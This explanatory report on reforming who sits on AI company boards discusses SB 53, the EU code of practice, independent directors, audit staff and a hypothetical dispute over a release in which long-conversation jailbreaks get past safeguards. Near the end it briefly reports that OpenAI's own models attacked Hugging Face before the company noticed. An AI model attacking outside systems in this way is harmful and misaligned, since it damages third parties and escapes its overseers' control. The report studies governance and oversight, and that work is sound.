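A decisive vote can be useful even if it drives some people away. OpenAI's founders never formed the company they wanted in 2017 because nobody had one. Murati named Soumith Chintala the new chief technology officer on the day she announced Zoph's exit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

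Outside directors, though, lose a valuable source of information when a dissenting co-founder leaves, because co-founders are harder to question once they work for a competitor. OpenAI's outside directors would have learned much less about Altman in 2023 if Sutskever had resigned instead of writing his memo.

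## Proposals for changing who sits on AI company boards

Neither of the two main AI laws now in force, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, sets rules on who may sit on an AI company's board. Reformers have worked mostly through stock exchange rules, company charters and agreements with state officials. Some proposals would replace certain directors, while others would keep the same directors and give them better information.

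### What AI laws require of boards

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides what role its directors have.

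The law's whistleblower rules affect directors more, because they give directors a source of information that the chief executive is not supposed to filter. A large developer must let employees who manage its most serious risks report dangers anonymously. It must share those reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

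But a quarterly report may arrive after a release, and the channel covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the law, including breaches of the company's own plan. It would not have covered Mira Murati's 2022 complaints about management at OpenAI. It might have covered her later claim that Sam Altman misrepresented the need for a safety review, if a published plan had required that review.

New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, so neither state's rules are secure.

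The EU's AI Act places its duties on the companies that provide models. The closest thing to a rule for boards is in a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose other methods, and that the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026. Under the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a large company is presumed to have divided up responsibility for risk properly if, among other things:

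- a specific board committee or an independent body oversees how the company manages serious risks;
- an executive who does not run research or products monitors those risks;
- someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate.

Boards must also oversee the staff, money, information and computing power that people with these jobs receive. The code doesn't require the committee's members to be independent.

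The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of 12 developers had a board-level risk committee or something close to it. Anthropic, one of the three, had no designated committee at the time but has since formed one. In most of the 12 companies, the chief executive had wide discretion over releases and the board did little to challenge it.

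### A majority of independent directors

Nasdaq requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed the same condition on OpenAI. With a majority, outside directors can act without an executive's vote, which OpenAI's outside directors could not do in November 2023.

The value of requiring independent directors depends on who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that OpenAI's board will interpret its own independence test too narrowly, and calls for the attorneys general to check its decisions. The EU code has a stricter definition for outside assessors, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Applying that definition to directors would probably exclude Bret Taylor, whose company builds products on OpenAI's models. Read literally,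 it would also exclude anyone who relies on a director's fee, so it would need some changes.

Even a strict test of independence would not cover who can remove the directors. SpaceX has an independent majority by its own count, but those directors cannot dismiss Elon Musk. The research on co-opted boards also found that conventional independence made little difference to whether boards dismissed weak chief executives. An independent majority is still a sensible minimum, because outsiders who want to act need the votes, but it is probably the easiest reform for companies to satisfy without changing anything.

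### A chair who is not an executive

Britain's governance code for listed companies recommends a chair who is independent when appointed, and shareholders have proposed an independent chair for Meta. A chair normally sets the agenda and runs the meetings, so a non-executive chair can make sure the board discusses the chief executive's performance. Executives chair the boards of Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, while OpenAI already has a non-executive chair.

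Companies with an executive chair usually argue that a lead independent director does the same work as an independent chair. That depends on the lead director's powers, such as whether they can call a full board meeting and add items to its agenda without the chair's consent.

The chair matters more if the post carries a casting vote. Anthropic's charter gave that vote to the chief executive while one of the trust's seats was empty in 2026. If a chair chosen from the trust's appointees had held it instead, those appointees would have won a 3–3 split with the other directors.

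OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that having an executive as chair does not always make it much harder for directors to remove a chief executive. Greg Brockman chaired the board when four other directors dismissed Sam Altman without telling Brockman first. An experienced outside chair might still have helped by insisting that the four line up a successor first.

### Limits on founders and relatives

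A company could allow only one founder, or one member of a family, on its board at a time. Nasdaq's rule only stops an executive's close relative from counting as an independent director. Few critics of the AI companies seem to have asked for a stricter limit, though it is easy to argue for one. If Altman had been the only founder on OpenAI's board in November 2023, the three outside directors could have dismissed him 3–1 without needing the vote of his co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

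At Anthropic, such a rule would remove either Dario or Daniela Amodei from the board. But the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they would choose who filled the empty seat and could pick a friend. The rule would have more effect if it also gave someone else the right to fill the seat.

Limiting founders to a single board seat might also make disputes between them worse. Musk and his OpenAI co-founders failed to agree in 2017 on how to divide seven seats, and having only one for a founder would have given them even more reason to fight. Outside directors would also lose an insider who could contradict the chief executive, unless founders without a seat were guaranteed the right to speak to them privately.

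### Directors elected by employees

In Germany, employees elect half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 staff, but shareholders' representatives can choose the chair, who breaks ties. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2018 that employees elect at least 40% of directors at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, but Congress did not pass the bill. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a possible "race to the top" in which companies adopting AI give employees a place on the board. The paper focuses on job losses, so it only indirectly supports using employee directors to oversee the safety of AI models.

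A director elected by employees could tell outside directors what staff know about a model and how they might react to a decision. In 2023, Sutskever badly misjudged how OpenAI's staff would react to Altman's dismissal. If the six-member board had included a seventh director elected by staff, the four who wanted to dismiss Altman would still have won 4–3, even if that director had supported him. The four might have learned from the employee director in time that most employees would side with Altman, but that director might equally have warned Altman of their plan.

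Employees of AI companies own valuable shares, so they may elect a director who opposes any delay that could lower the share price, or who supports the chief executive most likely to raise it. One answer is to let only the safety staff vote, but the chief executive could then influence the election by deciding whom to hire for those teams. Employee directors therefore seem better suited to informing a board than to holding its deciding votes.

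### Directors without equity

Directors who own no shares lose nothing personally if they delay a profitable model. Anthropic requires the trustees who choose most of its directors to be financially disinterested, but does not require this of the directors themselves. OpenAI said before the 2023 crisis that its independent directors held no equity.

A ban on directors owning shares leaves other financial interests in place, such as a director's own company buying from or selling to the AI company. The organisation that a director serves may also have a financial interest. For example, the OpenAI Foundation will receive extra shares in OpenAI if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation's safety committee towards speed, even if no member owns shares.

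Removing financial interests also means relying more on directors' judgement and integrity. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing Anthropic's trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The same is true of any director without a financial interest, but owning shares would hardly make directors better judges of public safety. A better rule would be to pay them a fixed fee and limit their other dealings with the company. This would not have helped OpenAI's outside directors in 2023, who had no shares and lost to employees who owned some.

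### A parent board with separate directors

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company it controls. To separate the two organizations, Not For Private Gain called for another director who would serve only the Foundation and for a Foundation chief executive who is independent of the company. OpenAI has since added the director. Not For Private Gain also asks OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

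The two boards need not be completely separate. If four of the nine shared directors gave up their seats at the company, the directors who served only the Foundation could overrule a unanimous company board.

OpenAI objects that separate boards would fragment its governance, but Foundation directors can stay informed by attending the company's meetings as observers, as Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano do.

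Investors could put up more resistance. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's shareholders can remove directors with two-thirds of the votes, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted 26% of the shares against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. Even if the removal succeeded, the Foundation could choose the replacement. Investors would therefore struggle to take control, but they could make a public fight expensive by refusing to provide more money.

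### Staff and direct access for outside directors

In 2024, OpenAI made its safety committee independent of management and said in its *Update on safety and security practices* that company leaders would brief the committee on tests of major models. Part-time directors who rely on such briefings may not notice what is missing. Not For Private Gain calls for the committee to have full-time staff and expert consultants. Its later update proposes that OpenAI publish figures for the money, people and access to technology it gives the committee.

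*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a more permanent arrangement, in which an internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board. Audits of decision-making cost the least and their findings stay valid longest, but they can be misleading if nobody checks the technology. The credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 data breach, but failed to fix known flaws in its software. Gomez and colleagues consider it most flexible to have an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, because the most sensitive information can then stay with employees.

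Auditors would be more useful if managers had to record disagreements before making a decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who made the decision. The challenger's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going ahead.

These arrangements cost money, take up engineers' time and require experts who are already scarce. Outsiders may also suspect a company's own auditors of "marking one's own homework", as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, especially where a founder dominates the company. The board can reduce that danger by hiring the head of audit, setting their pay and reserving the right to dismiss them.

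A chief executive may tell a strict board less, as in Adams and Ferreira's model, but a committee with its own staff relies less on what the chief executive shares.

### An example: a dispute over a release

Suppose a company plans to release a model in 21 days. A safety committee of three independent directors can delay the release by majority vote. A week before the release, managers intend to tell the committee that the model's safeguards blocked all 200 attempts to get help with a cyberattack. This is accurate, but the testers made those attempts in short conversations. In 150 longer conversations, the safeguards failed six times (4%). A manager thought the longer test was unrealistic and left it out of the briefing.

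If the committee has its own staff, the staff find the longer test in the company's records two days after it finishes. They speak to the tester without managers present and learn that real attackers often use long conversations. The committee questions the chief executive, who says that a delay will cost $10 million a day and that attackers can already use a competitor's model. Two directors vote for a two-week delay and one votes against. Engineers improve the safeguards, which then fail in five of 1,000 longer attempts.

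| | Briefings only | Staff and direct access |
|---|---|---|
| What the committee learns | No failures in 200 short attempts | Also six failures in 150 longer attempts |
| When it learns this | 7 days before the planned release | 19 days before |
| Decision | No objection | Two-week delay, by 2–1 |
| Failure rate in long conversations at release | 4% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks per 50,000 long attempts | 2,000 | 250 |
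| Revenue delayed | None | $140 million |

The directors have the same powers in both columns. With briefings alone there is no dispute, because they see nothing to object to.

The committee needs permanent staff for this, since ordering a special review would probably have been too slow. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, and they cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases. Staff who already know the company's systems can answer a narrow question in days. Managers who expect the committee's staff to read the test records also have less reason to omit a bad result from the next briefing.

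Better information would not settle whether $140 million is too much to pay for 1,750 fewer successful attacks, or whether the attackers would just use another model. A founder with enough votes could also still replace the two directors. But the founder would have to override a specific written warning, which would be harder to defend later than failing to notice the problem.

### Whether regulation should do the work instead

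Sceptics doubt that any directors, however they are chosen, can withstand pressure from a company's staff and investors, and the lawyers writing in LegalTech News drew a similar lesson from Altman's return in 2023. On this view, the reforms above would put better-informed directors on boards without giving them more power.

Rosenbacke and colleagues add that competition limits what even a strong board can achieve. A company that pauses alone may lose its place while its competitors carry on, so the world may be no safer. They want an outside supervisor with authority to stop a company, introduced in three stages. Companies would first publish who can stop a release or a training run. They would then give an outsider that power by contract, and finally the law would make the arrangement binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for the first stage now. To satisfy them, a company would have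 to name a person, give a date and a measurable number, and say whether anyone had used or tested the power to stop. Kolter's testimony about two delays at OpenAI meets only part of this standard.

A rule that applied to every developer would also weaken employees' threat to leave, which helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023. Employees who disliked a safety delay would face the same rule at a competitor. The rule would have helped less in that dispute, which was about whether directors could trust Altman, because a regulator could hardly have made that judgement for them.

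Regulators also depend on companies' internal oversight. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking that plan. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need one. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but discovery can take time. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. A company with poor internal oversight may not know that it has an incident to report.

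After that attack, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Audits would help a regulator, but directors would still have to act on the findings between inspections. Regulation and board reform therefore support each other, and the law could combine them by requiring large developers to give an independent safety committee its own staff. SB 53 does not require this. The EU code comes closer by making boards responsible for overseeing the resources for managing risk, but signing it is voluntary.
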